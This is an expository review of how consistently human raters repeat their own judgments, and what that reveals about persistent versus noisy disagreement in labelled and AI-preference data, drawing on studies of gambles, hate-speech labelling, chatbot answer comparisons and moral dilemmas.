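Suppose 40% of raters choose A twice, 28% choose B twice, and 32% reverse. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.32 gives e = 0.2 or e = 0.8, and the model rules out 0.8. The predicted share choosing A twice minus the predicted share choosing B twice is (2p − 1)(1 − 2e), which must equal 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12. With e = 0.2, 2p − 1 = 0.2, so p = 0.6. The model therefore estimates that 60% of raters truly prefer A and 40% truly prefer B. Only 56% of the recorded choices went to A because random errors pull the recorded split towards 50–50.

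Birnbaum and Bahra use two invented participants, Jane and Joe, to show why counting choices isn't enough. Each faces 20 blocks of trials, and each block contains two similar problems in which one gamble is better by any standard. Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times out of 40 and Joe picks it 12 times. In nine blocks Jane reverses herself, picking the better gamble in one problem and the worse in the other, which implies an error rate of 34%. At that rate, someone who always preferred the better gamble would still pick the worse one in both problems in about 2.3 of the 20 blocks, and Jane does so in two. Joe reverses himself in only four blocks, which implies an error rate of 11%. At that rate, errors alone should almost never make him pick the worse gamble in both problems, yet he does so in four blocks. Error alone could therefore explain Jane's choices but not Joe's, even though she picked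 the worse gamble slightly more often.

The model predicts that as many people will switch from A to B as from B to A, and that fewer than half will switch at all, so data can contradict it. If 14 people switched one way and two the other, something must have changed between the two judgments.

However, this test does not check whether everyone errs at the same rate. The earlier figures of 40%, 28% and 32% would also arise if 24% of raters always chose A, 12% always chose B and 64% tossed a coin. The coin-tossers would add 16 points to each consistent group and account for all the reversals. So the same data fit both a population in which everyone has a true preference and errs a fifth of the time, and one in which only 36% have any steady preference. Since τ = 0.35 in both populations, the figures determine τ but not p or e.

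More repetitions would eventually separate these two populations. After ten independent judgments, about 11% of the first population would have given the same answer every time, compared with 36% of the second. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) asked 220 participants to judge each problem four times and fitted a model with two error rates per problem. Birnbaum reports that an earlier study with Gutierrez rejected equal error rates across people in favour of a model in which some people are noisier than others. Few raters would judge the same pair of chatbot answers ten times independently, though, so it may be easier to ask them whether they have a preference.

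### Offering raters a way out

A "no preference" option measures α directly, as the share of raters who choose it. The share choosing A minus the share choosing B still gives μ. If the 64% who tossed coins above really had no preference, 24% of raters would choose A, 12% would choose B and 64% would choose "no preference", so most of the apparent disagreement would disappear.

Repeated forced choices do put an upper limit on α, the share of responses that express no preference. People who choose at random reverse their choice half the time, so α can be at most twice the reversal rate. A reversal rate of 32% allows an α of up to 64%, which isn't much help, but a rate of 5% would mean that at least 90% of the responses expressed a preference.

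All this assumes that raters without a preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. They may instead click whichever answer is on the left, and then forced choices don't even determine μ. For example, if 10% of raters prefer A, 40% prefer B, and 50% have no preference and click on the left, where the form always shows A, then A would win 60–40 although four times as many people prefer B. On a repeat with the same positions, the left-clickers would choose A again, and their habit would also count as persistent disagreement with the people who prefer B. Choosing the positions at random for each showing restores the fair coin. Always swapping them would make τ come out too low, because the left-clickers would reverse every time.

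A single "no preference" button still combines people who find the answers equally good with people who can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that measuring each group's share requires separate buttons. If raters see the same pair twice with the option available, a developer can also learn whether the same people abstain both times. But the model treats every click on that button as a sincere answer, and a tired rater may well use it to avoid reading two long answers.

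Saravanan and colleagues ran their tests on 360 simulated pairs, with no real raters. A third of the pairs called for averaging out noise, a third for personalising and a third for asking a better question, and all three groups had the same mix of splits. A rule using only single forced choices did no better than chance. Repeats identified the pairs that needed personalising, the abstention option identified those that needed a better question, and only the two together reliably sorted all three groups. Because the researchers built the simulated populations from the theorem's assumptions, the results confirm the algebra and show that the estimators can work with modest samples (at most 64 repeats per pair, alongside 512 single choices), but they can't show how real raters behave.

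### When the assumptions fail

The identity assumes that each rater judges afresh both times, with the same underlying odds. Real raters can violate this assumption in ways that raise or lower τ.

Memory inflates the estimate of τ. Suppose the split is 60–40 and raters judging afresh would reverse 36% of the time, so that τ = 0.24. If a quarter of them remember their first answer and repeat it, only 27% reverse and τ appears to be 0.42. In the extreme case, raters who chose at random the first time and remembered every answer would look the same as two groups with stable, opposing preferences. To reduce the effect of memory, researchers can put other tasks between the two judgments. In one of their two studies, Birnbaum and Bahra placed at least 107 other problems between two showings of the same one. A temporary mood that lasts through both judgments also inflates the estimate, and filler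 problems in the same session can't remove that effect.

A real change of mind pushes τ down. Someone who sincerely preferred the long answer in March and sincerely prefers the short one in April counts as a reversal, just like someone who clicked carelessly. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, separate the two by showing each problem twice in each of several sessions. They treat reversals within a session as error and allow true preferences to change between sessions. For instance, 18% of raters might reverse within a session, which implies an error rate of 10%, while 26% reverse between sessions. If a share c changed their true preference in the meantime, then

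0.26 = (1 − c) × 0.18 + c × 0.82

because someone whose preference has changed will give two different answers unless they make exactly one error. This gives c = 0.125, or one person in eight.

Some evidence suggests that such changes happen, at least with gambles. Birnbaum describes people who reversed all 20 of their choices from one block of trials to another, which random slips would almost never produce. Birnbaum and Wan report that people reverse less often between blocks that are close together in time. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that Birnbaum's tests for dependence between choices had unknown false-positive rates and that the results did not replicate within participants, but Birnbaum rejected both criticisms. For AI answers, this means that anyone who calls a preference persistent has to say over what period. A preference that lasts for an afternoon may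 be worth adapting to in that afternoon's conversation but not in one a month later.

As Saravanan and colleagues note, τ also includes any consistent misreading of the task, which repeats just as a taste does. Birnbaum and Bahra found a steady choice that looks like a mistake. They repeatedly gave 102 students two similar problems. In one, students could draw from an urn with 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12, or from an urn with 85 tickets worth $96, five worth $90 and ten worth $12. The first urn gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. The median student chose the worse urn in 69% of these tests, and 67 students chose the worse urn in both problems of a block more often than they chose the better urn in both.

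Differences in carelessness also raise τ. Suppose everybody who has a preference prefers A, but half the raters always choose it and the other half click at random without reading the answers. A gets 75% of the choices. Two different raters disagree 37.5% of the time, and the same rater asked twice gives different answers 25% of the time on average, so τ is 0.25. A third of the disagreement comes from the persistent difference between raters who read and raters who don't, even though nobody prefers B.

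Some raters also won't come back for the second round. If careful raters are more likely to return, their low reversal rate will make the whole group's disagreement look more persistent than it is. Both disagreement rates should come from the same people judging the same pairs.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

Some raters have a definite view that more than one response is right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in ratings that researchers use to check "judge" models, which are language models that grade other AI systems' output in place of people. The paper's framework starts from the set of options that a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. An error, such as overlooking an option, may change that set. The form may then make the rater pick one option from the set,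 and the researchers model this step separately from the error.

Suppose 60% of raters answer "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic, and 40% answer "no". Perhaps 60% think only "yes" is reasonable and 40% think only "no" is. Or perhaps 30% accept only "yes", 10% accept only "no", and 60% accept either and split evenly when forced to choose. In the second case, only 10% of raters would object to a "yes", compared with 40% in the first.

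Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced choices reveal how many people hold each view only if the form has an option for every view. Here the form would need a "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Repeating the question isn't enough, because a rater who accepts either answer but habitually clicks "no" will do so again. If another rater habitually clicks "yes", the difference will be counted in τ as a lasting disagreement, even though each would accept the other's answer.

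In simulations of using human ratings to pick the best judge model, Guerdan and colleagues found that forcing raters to choose one option often did more harm than rater error, even when raters endorsed the wrong set of options 30% of the time. Rater error has limited influence on which model ranks first because every model is compared against the same ratings. It had a large effect, however, on estimates of how much content was toxic. The framework assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate, which the gambling research gives reason to doubt.

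Guerdan and colleagues then used real ratings from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so nobody knows how many raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried different assumptions about this share and compared five judge models on how often they would make the same decision as the human raters about which comments to allow. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of the five when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was the best at 30% or 40%.

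## Asking the same raters again two weeks later

Researchers rarely ask raters to judge the same material twice. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on computational linguistics, and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported test-retest agreement. That is very few for a field that depends on labelled text, even though many of the 80,000 involve no human labelling. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation. Papers that gave a reason for the repeats usually mentioned quality control, and none treated a rater's inconsistency as informative in itself. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects, and very few had ever measured whether raters agreed with their own earlier labels. One said of checking one's own labels,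 "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Two studies led by Gavin Abercrombie brought raters back after at least two weeks, though the raters labelled texts rather than choosing between AI answers. The figures may not carry over to preference data, because raters can pick the better of two poems by taste alone, whereas they have a definition to apply when deciding whether a comment is hateful. Still, both studies report how often raters agreed with each other and with themselves, the two rates needed to estimate how much disagreement lasts.

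### Hate speech in two languages

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English. Each rater labelled 96 reader comments from the Fox News website as hateful or not hateful, half in English and half in German translation. Raters were given a one-sentence definition and had to pick the more likely label when unsure. Between two and eight weeks later, they labelled the same comments again, half in the same language as before and half in the other. Twenty-eight people finished both rounds, and the results cover the 22 who also labelled every attention check correctly.

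Two raters gave a comment the same label 64.2% of the time (kappa 0.29), and a rater repeated their own earlier label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). The paper mentions an earlier study of abusive language in which the kappa for raters' agreement with themselves was 0.89. Those raters were experts working under closer supervision, so training may make people much more consistent.

Raters repeated their label 76.9% of the time when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same. The researchers had expected the opposite, because swear words and slurs tend to feel weaker in a second language. They suspect that 96 comments were too few to isolate any effect of language. The 4.6-point gap also suggests how much these percentages can vary by chance.

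Individual raters repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their labels. Tossing a coin for every comment would reproduce about half of the earlier labels, so the rater at 20.0% must have systematically reversed most of their judgments, perhaps by mixing up the two options. Yet this rater had passed the attention checks in both rounds. The other 21 raters repeated 77.1% of their labels on average.

The majority label across all 22 raters matched its earlier value on 88.4% of comments, so it was much more consistent than the individual raters. A group can therefore produce repeatable labels even though its members change their answers. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) recommend repeating whole data collections to check whether the results stay stable over time. This is a good test of a dataset, but it can't show whether any one person would judge the same way again.

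### Four tasks with disputed texts

In the second study, *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 texts from each of four existing datasets, choosing texts the original raters had strongly disagreed on. In two of the tasks, raters decided whether a post was offensive and whether a text was positive, negative or objective. In the entailment task, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not). Thirty American crowdworkers began the study, and 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

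| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with themselves | Share of disagreement that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

The paper does not report the last column, which is calculated from the other two as explained below. Much of the agreement in the table would be expected by chance. Overall kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.04 between different raters and 0.23 between the same rater's first and second answers.

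The 16 raters were about equally consistent, repeating between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels. The standard deviation across raters was 4.3 percentage points, and with 200 texts each, chance alone would produce about 3. So the inconsistency did not come mainly from a few careless people, since every rater reversed their label on roughly a quarter of these texts.

Entailment had the largest lasting share of disagreement, although the researchers had expected offensiveness and sentiment to be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks. Entailment looks like a matter of logic, but people may have different, steady standards for how much a sentence implies.

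### How much of the disagreement lasted

Subtracting the rate at which raters disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other gives the persistent part of the disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues show that this difference equals τ/2 when there are two labels. Neither paper does the subtraction, but both report the rates it requires. In the four-task study, raters disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time, a difference of 7.5 points, or a little over a fifth of the disagreement. In the hate-speech study, using only the comments that came back in the same language, the rates are 35.8% and 27.7%. The difference is 8.1 points, or 23% of the disagreement, which makes τ about 0.16.

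Sentiment and entailment have three labels, so τ as defined for two options does not apply to them. The subtraction still works, though. If a rater's chances of choosing the three labels for a text are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the rater repeats a label with probability q₁² + q₂² + q₃². Two different raters agree with a probability that uses the average chances instead. It follows that

D_diff − D_same = variance of q₁ + variance of q₂ + variance of q₃

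where the variances are across raters.

By these figures, a person who rates the same items twice disagrees with themselves nearly four fifths as much as two different people disagree with each other. How reliable is that estimate?

The samples are small. In the hate-speech study, raters' consistency varied so much that the average has a margin of error of about 7 points, almost as large as the gap it helps to estimate. The comments that changed language give a lasting share of 35% instead of 23%. Across all the comments the lasting share is 29%, but it would be about 36% without the rater who reversed nearly everything, if agreement between the others stayed at 64.2%. The four-task figures are more precise, with a margin of about 2 points on the self-agreement rate, but that margin does not account for the choice of texts.

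The four-task study used texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, so both agreement rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary texts. The effect on the lasting share is harder to guess. Raters can disagree about a text because they hold different views or because they are unsure what to make of it, and choosing texts with past disagreement would include both kinds of text.

Raters who remember their earlier labels and repeat them inflate the lasting share. If raters had no lasting differences, the apparent lasting share would equal the share of labels they remembered and repeated, so remembering 23% of the labels would account for the whole gap in the four-task study. That seems like a lot to remember after two weeks and 200 texts, but if raters remembered even 10%, the true gap would be 4.6 points instead of 7.5.

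Choices between AI answers might also give a different result, for two reasons. First, some people apply the word "hateful" more freely than others, which counts as persistent disagreement on every comment. This strictness has no obvious counterpart when a rater must choose between two answers, since a harsh judge is harsh on both, so the lasting share would be smaller for comparisons. Second, people may compare more consistently than they label. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were, either by rating each on a nine-point scale or by picking the most and least positive of four. When the researchers split the judgments at random into two halves, the rankings from each half correlated at 0.98 for the picks and 0.95 for the ratings, and the advantage was larger with fewer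 judgments per term. However, this is evidence about averages over many people, and the researchers retested individuals only on the rating scale.

### A matrix for reading the two rates together

*Consistency is Key* proposes sorting texts, or whole tasks, into four cells by whether each kind of agreement is high or low. The percentages are the share of the 200 disputed texts in each cell.

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
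|---|---|---|
| **High agreement with themselves** | Subjective: people hold different views (14.5%) | Straightforward (40%) |
| **Low agreement with themselves** | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor work (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changed values (9%) |

If these readings are right, only about one in seven of the disputed texts was subjective, and more than a third were ambiguous or difficult. Abercrombie and colleagues expected few texts in the bottom-right cell, and the algebra above supports that expectation. If raters judge independently and with the same odds both times, they can't agree with each other more than with themselves, apart from sampling error. A text could still fall in that cell because of where the dividing lines are drawn, or because the raters all changed their minds in the same direction, perhaps after a major public event.

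In the hate-speech study, the rate at which raters disagreed with each other on a comment and the rate at which they contradicted themselves had a correlation of 0.62 across comments. If all raters had the same odds of giving each label to a comment, the two rates would be equal apart from sampling error, and the correlation would be close to 1. If raters instead held stable but opposing views, they would be consistent even on the most disputed comments, and there would be little or no correlation. The observed correlation is in between, so raters contradicted themselves on many of the comments they disagreed about.

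To test the matrix, Abercrombie and colleagues asked two postdoctoral researchers to classify each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two resolved their disagreements by discussing them with a third researcher. If the matrix works, texts in different categories should have different patterns of agreement. The patterns did not differ significantly (p = 0.26), and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments failed to validate the theory.

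This failure does not count heavily against the matrix, because the readers' descriptions were a poor standard to test it against. Before their discussion, the two readers agreed with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensiveness, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora, which is barely better than chance. The placement of each text was also unreliable. With 16 raters, the self-agreement rate for a single text has a margin of error of about 21 points, easily enough to move the text from one cell to another. Still, the failure means that the interpretation of the cells so far rests on argument alone. It would be risky to call a particular disputed text subjective because a handful of people repeated their labels.

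Even a working matrix wouldn't separate two problems that need different fixes. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions don't settle the answer, from impossibility, where the text lacks the necessary information. Clearer instructions would help with ambiguity but not with impossibility. Both would presumably produce low agreement between raters and within each rater over time, so both would end up in the bottom-left cell.

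### How long to wait

Researchers have not agreed on an interval between ratings that is long enough to limit raters' memory of their first answers and short enough to limit changes of mind. Of the 56 papers in the review, 15 did not give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. The longer gaps ranged from a few minutes to a year.

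In two of the papers, people became less consistent with their own earlier answers as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed raters 180 terms a second time, from minutes to days later, and 37% of the repeated ratings differed from the first. Any change on the nine-point scale counted as a difference, though, and the ratings that changed did so by only 1.27 points on average. Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, measured how consistently people matched the words of Chinese sentences to those of their English translations. Agreement with their own earlier work was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two and 94.5% after a month. This task has detailed rules and leaves little room for taste, yet the rate of disagreement tripled between one week and a month.

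Consistency may fall over time because raters forget their first answers, in which case the later figure is more trustworthy, or because the raters themselves change, in which case the later figure mixes that change with error. In the hate-speech study, raters who returned after eight weeks were no less consistent than those who returned after two, as one would expect if they had forgotten most of their first answers by week two and their opinions had not changed much. But the comparison included only 22 raters. The researchers say only that two weeks may be long enough, and *Consistency is Key* adopted the same interval partly because of this evidence.

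Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) studied memory more directly and over longer gaps in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*. They found that after four months or more, respondents usually could not recall their earlier answers, and concluded that memory causes little error after that long. Waiting four months would therefore reduce the risk of memory effects, but more raters may drop out or change their views in that time.

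### Raters who learn as they work

Some answers change between rounds because raters come to understand what they are rating differently, not because of error or a change of taste. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed argued that retesting is especially important for subjective tasks because, as people label data, "your understanding of the construct will change".

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. Their 25 raters included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. They read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person used. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

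On average, raters kept 65% of their original technique labels. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, reads much like kappa, and here gave partial credit for overlapping sets of techniques. Alpha was 0.44 between the same rater's first and second labels. Between different raters, it was 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. These alphas imply that very roughly 18% of the disagreement lasted, close to the share in the other two studies. The comparison is rough because the within-rater and between-rater alphas correct for chance differently.

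But the changes followed a pattern. Raters used "Labeling" 46% more often in the second round and "Liking" 25% less often, although the total number of labels hardly changed. They most often switched from "Liking" to "Labeling". If raters had only been making random slips at a constant rate, each technique's total should have stayed about the same. Markiewicz and colleagues think that raters were replacing broad, intuitive categories with more specific ones. The raters also became more certain of their answers and faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6.

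It is less clear whether they became better. The strongest evidence that they did is that language models learned slightly more from the second set of labels. Given 30 labelled dialogues as examples, a model scored 0.536 with second-round labels and 0.521 with first-round ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers scored the models against labels that the same people had given in the two weeks between the rounds. If the raters' habits had shifted early in the project, the second-round labels would match those in-between labels better whether or not the raters had improved. The researchers had also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, which may have caused part of the shift. At the end, raters reported a heavier workload and a lower opinion of their own performance. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as learners becoming aware of their mistakes, but tiredness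 might also explain it.

Shared learning can make the estimate of persistent disagreement too low. Suppose every rater marks a dialogue as "Liking" in the first round and, after two weeks with the definitions, as "Labeling" in the second. The raters agree perfectly with each other in both rounds, but all of them change their answer. Subtracting the rate of self-disagreement from the rate of disagreement between raters would then give a negative amount of persistent disagreement. In a milder case, the result is positive but still too low, because changes due to learning are counted as noise.

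Something like this may have happened in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where raters scored texts for subjectivity. When two of them rescored a subset, each rater's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's new scores (0.68) than with their own old ones. They may have converged on a common understanding of the scale, but the subset deliberately included texts on which their first scores had been far apart. Scores that are far apart partly by chance will tend to be closer the next time, even if the raters' understanding of the scale hasn't changed.

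A researcher can check for shared learning by seeing whether most changes go in the same direction, as they did from "Liking" to "Labeling". Repeating some items within each round as well as between rounds, as in Birnbaum and Wan's design for gambles, would also help distinguish learning from guessing.

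## Repeated choices between AI answers and in moral dilemmas

Raters who compare AI answers rather than label texts may have only a slight preference between the answers, so near-ties could cause much of the instability in preference data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters chose between the same AI answers twice.

### The same choice three days later

The queries came from the participants' own ChatGPT accounts. A chatbot answered each query twice, once with access to facts about the participant's life and once without. For each person, a language model then picked the 15 pairs of answers in which those facts made the biggest difference, so few of the pairs can have been nearly identical. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

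| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but only ten people made them, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 15-point gap between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but samples this small would produce a gap of that size about one time in six even if strength made no difference.

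If every choice were equally firm, a 68% rate of matching repeated choices would mean that each rater picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, because p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68 when p = 0.8. The interval of 57–77% would correspond to picking the favourite 69–87% of the time.

Slight preferences explain only part of this instability. Of the 24 choices that changed, 12 were first rated "slightly better" and 12 "much better", and leaving out the slight preferences raises consistency only from 68% to 74%. Some of the 24 may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. That rating made up 18% of the judgments in the main study, and if it was as common on the repeat, only ten or eleven of the changes were reversals.

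The researchers trained and tested their reward model on strong preferences only. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people it had not been trained on, which is about how often the returning participants repeated their own strong preferences. The model may still have room to improve, because people who repeat 74% of their choices pick their usual favourite about 85% of the time.

Each person's pairs came from their own queries, so no two people judged the same pair. The study therefore measures how often people contradict themselves, but not how much of the disagreement between people this accounts for. It does suggest an upper limit on the share that comes from lasting differences. On a forced choice, two people disagree at most 50% of the time, when the population is evenly split. If people contradict themselves 32% of the time, lasting differences can account for at most 18 of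 those 50 points, or 36% of the disagreement. Sampling error alone would allow a limit anywhere from 14% to 54%, and the limit would be higher if many of the changed answers were moves to a tie.

### Why near-equal answers produce unstable choices

The Bradley-Terry model, which reward models use to turn scores into probabilities, also explains why close calls are unstable. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out a version with explicit noise. On each occasion, the rater's impression of an answer is its score r plus a random error, and the rater picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the errors follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel), then

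P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r₁ − r₂) / q))

where q is the typical size of the errors. With q = 1, this is the standard formula. Khorasani and colleagues let q vary from prompt to prompt, but the same reasoning applies to one rater with their own scores for the two answers.

| Lead of the favourite, in units of q | Chance of choosing it | Chance that a second choice differs |
|---|---|---|
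| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

When one answer is far ahead, the errors almost never close the gap. When the answers are nearly level, the errors decide.

A real and permanent difference in taste can therefore account for very little of the disagreement in the data. Suppose half the population prefers A and half prefers B, all by the same lead. Two people drawn at random disagree 50% of the time, regardless of the lead. If the lead is 2, people contradict themselves 21% of the time, and 58% of the disagreement is lasting. If the lead is 0.5, they contradict themselves 47% of the time, and only 6% is lasting. The preferences are equally permanent in both cases. So a low lasting share means that stable preferences are weak compared with the noise, but it doesn't prove that people lack them.

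From choices on a single pair, a researcher can estimate only the lead (how strongly the rater favors one option) divided by q (how erratic the rater is). Khorasani and colleagues point out that doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. A careful rater facing a near-tie can therefore look exactly like an erratic rater with a clear preference. To tell them apart, a researcher can add pairs in which one option is obviously better, since an erratic rater will also make mistakes on those.

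Researchers can also look for near-ties in the texts themselves. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) had two language models write several summaries of each article and asked raters to compare five pairs, with one summary from each model. On 100 news articles, raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. Raters chose more consistently on texts where the models were easier to distinguish, measured as the similarity among the more uniform model's summaries minus the similarity between the two models' summaries. This supports the near-tie explanation, but each pair contained different summaries, so a rater who switched models may have done so because the other model's summary was better in that pair.

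### Who should get the kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. Each took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 cases per session. Six cases appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The design included obvious cases that would expose an erratic rater.

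The analysis of the larger of the two experiments included the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half the questions. They saw each of the six cases twice per session, so some judged the same case 20 times. In one of the controversial cases, patient A would gain ten years of life, was underweight, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and could work 20 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, was obese, had no dependents, had waited three years and could work 40 hours. Patient A received 52.9% of the choices.

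In the three uncontroversial cases, more than 99% of all choices went to the same patient, and participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. In the three controversial cases, they made their usual choice 86–88% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 50%, as expected from coin-tossing, to 100%. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time in each of the six cases.

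A figure of 86% here is not comparable with the 68% for AI answers, because it counts matches with a person's usual choice instead of matches between two occasions. If s is the share of a person's choices that match their usual one, the average rate at which people disagree with themselves is

D_same = 2 × (mean of s) × (1 − mean of s) − 2 × (variance of s)

In the first row of the table below, the mean is 0.858 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so D_same = 0.244 − 0.040 = 0.204. Boerstler and colleagues report the split, mean and standard deviation for each case, and the other columns are calculated from these.

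| Split between patients | Choices matching one's usual choice | Disagreement with oneself | Disagreement between people | Lasting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63–37 | 85.8% | 20% | 47% | 56% |
| 53–47 | 86.4% | 19% | 50% | 61% |
| 72–28 | 87.9% | 17% | 40% | 58% |

More than half of the disagreement on these cases appears to be stable over time, compared with roughly a fifth to a third in the studies of labelled text. The estimate is somewhat high because, with only 10 to 20 judgments per case, people look slightly steadier than they are. Correcting for this would lower the stable shares by two to five percentage points. Participants who see a case 20 times may also remember it or settle on a rule for it, and those who stay for two weeks may be unusually conscientious. The difference is still large, possibly because someone who believes that years of life matter most can apply that belief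 directly to a short list of numbers, while two chatbot answers may differ in dozens of ways, and a reader may notice different ones each time.

The near-perfect results on the easy cases make carelessness an unlikely explanation. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which would make them pick the obviously worse option in 5% of easy cases. These participants did so in less than 1%, although the researchers had excluded sessions with failed attention checks. Misclicks were also rare. When a window asked participants to confirm each choice, they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases.

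Haste doesn't explain the instability either. On all three controversial cases, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they followed it (in one case, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). The number of differences between the patients also mattered little, since the patients in one uncontroversial case differed on all five features and choices were still 99.0% stable.

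How close the two patients were in a participant's own view was a better predictor of stability. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate the weight they gave each feature, then calculated how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the controversial cases, stability rose with this distance (a correlation of 0.43). As Boerstler and colleagues note, a participant who considers two patients equally deserving may alternate between them without changing their views.

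Their second analysis appears to contradict the finding that most of the disagreement lasts, but the direct repeats are better evidence, though they cover only a few cases. The researchers trained a model on each participant's choices in a single session and compared its predictions with those of models from the same person's other sessions. In the larger experiment, models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time and models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, a gap the researchers found surprisingly small. However, the single-session models learned from only 60 choices, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions and so contained less error. Even a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without exception reached only 88.6% agreement between sessions.

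### Changes of mind over several sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They used eight features and repeated six cases twice per session. On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient.

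These percentages understate how much people waver. A person who tossed a coin for all six judgments over three sessions would tend to favour one patient by luck, so they would appear to follow a usual choice 66% of the time on average, rather than 50%.

Keswani and colleagues found more instability in cases that were difficult according to a participant's own estimated weights, among participants who considered more features, and among those who took longer. They conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't establish this, because the Bradley-Terry model produces the same pattern from fixed tastes and random errors. Their measure of difficulty also depends on how erratic a participant is, since erratic choices yield small estimated weights, which make every case look close for that person. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling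 each participant's weights to the same overall size.

The changes over time are stronger evidence. If tastes were fixed and the noise constant, a model of a person's choices would make errors at the same rate however old its training data were. Among the 153 participants who were least stable, both in their repeated choices and in the models fitted to each session, errors increased with the number of cases since training. This held for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Some of these people probably came to weigh the features differently, but growing fatigue could also have increased errors by making later choices harder to predict.

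Many of the steadier participants also changed, gradually using fewer features and relying more on the one they considered most important. They may have worked out what they believed, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. They acknowledge that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

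### Whether strong preferences predict other people's choices

A strong preference could reflect a difference in quality that nearly everyone would notice, or one person's intense dislike of something like bullet points. It should predict other people's choices only in the first case. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3, which records preferences on a scale from −3 to 3. They held out one rater's judgment of a pair, kept the pair if all the remaining raters preferred the same answer, and checked whether the held-out rater preferred it too.

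| Average strength among the other raters | Judgments set aside | Same answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 4.3 points. The gap was about the same in a larger portion of the dataset.

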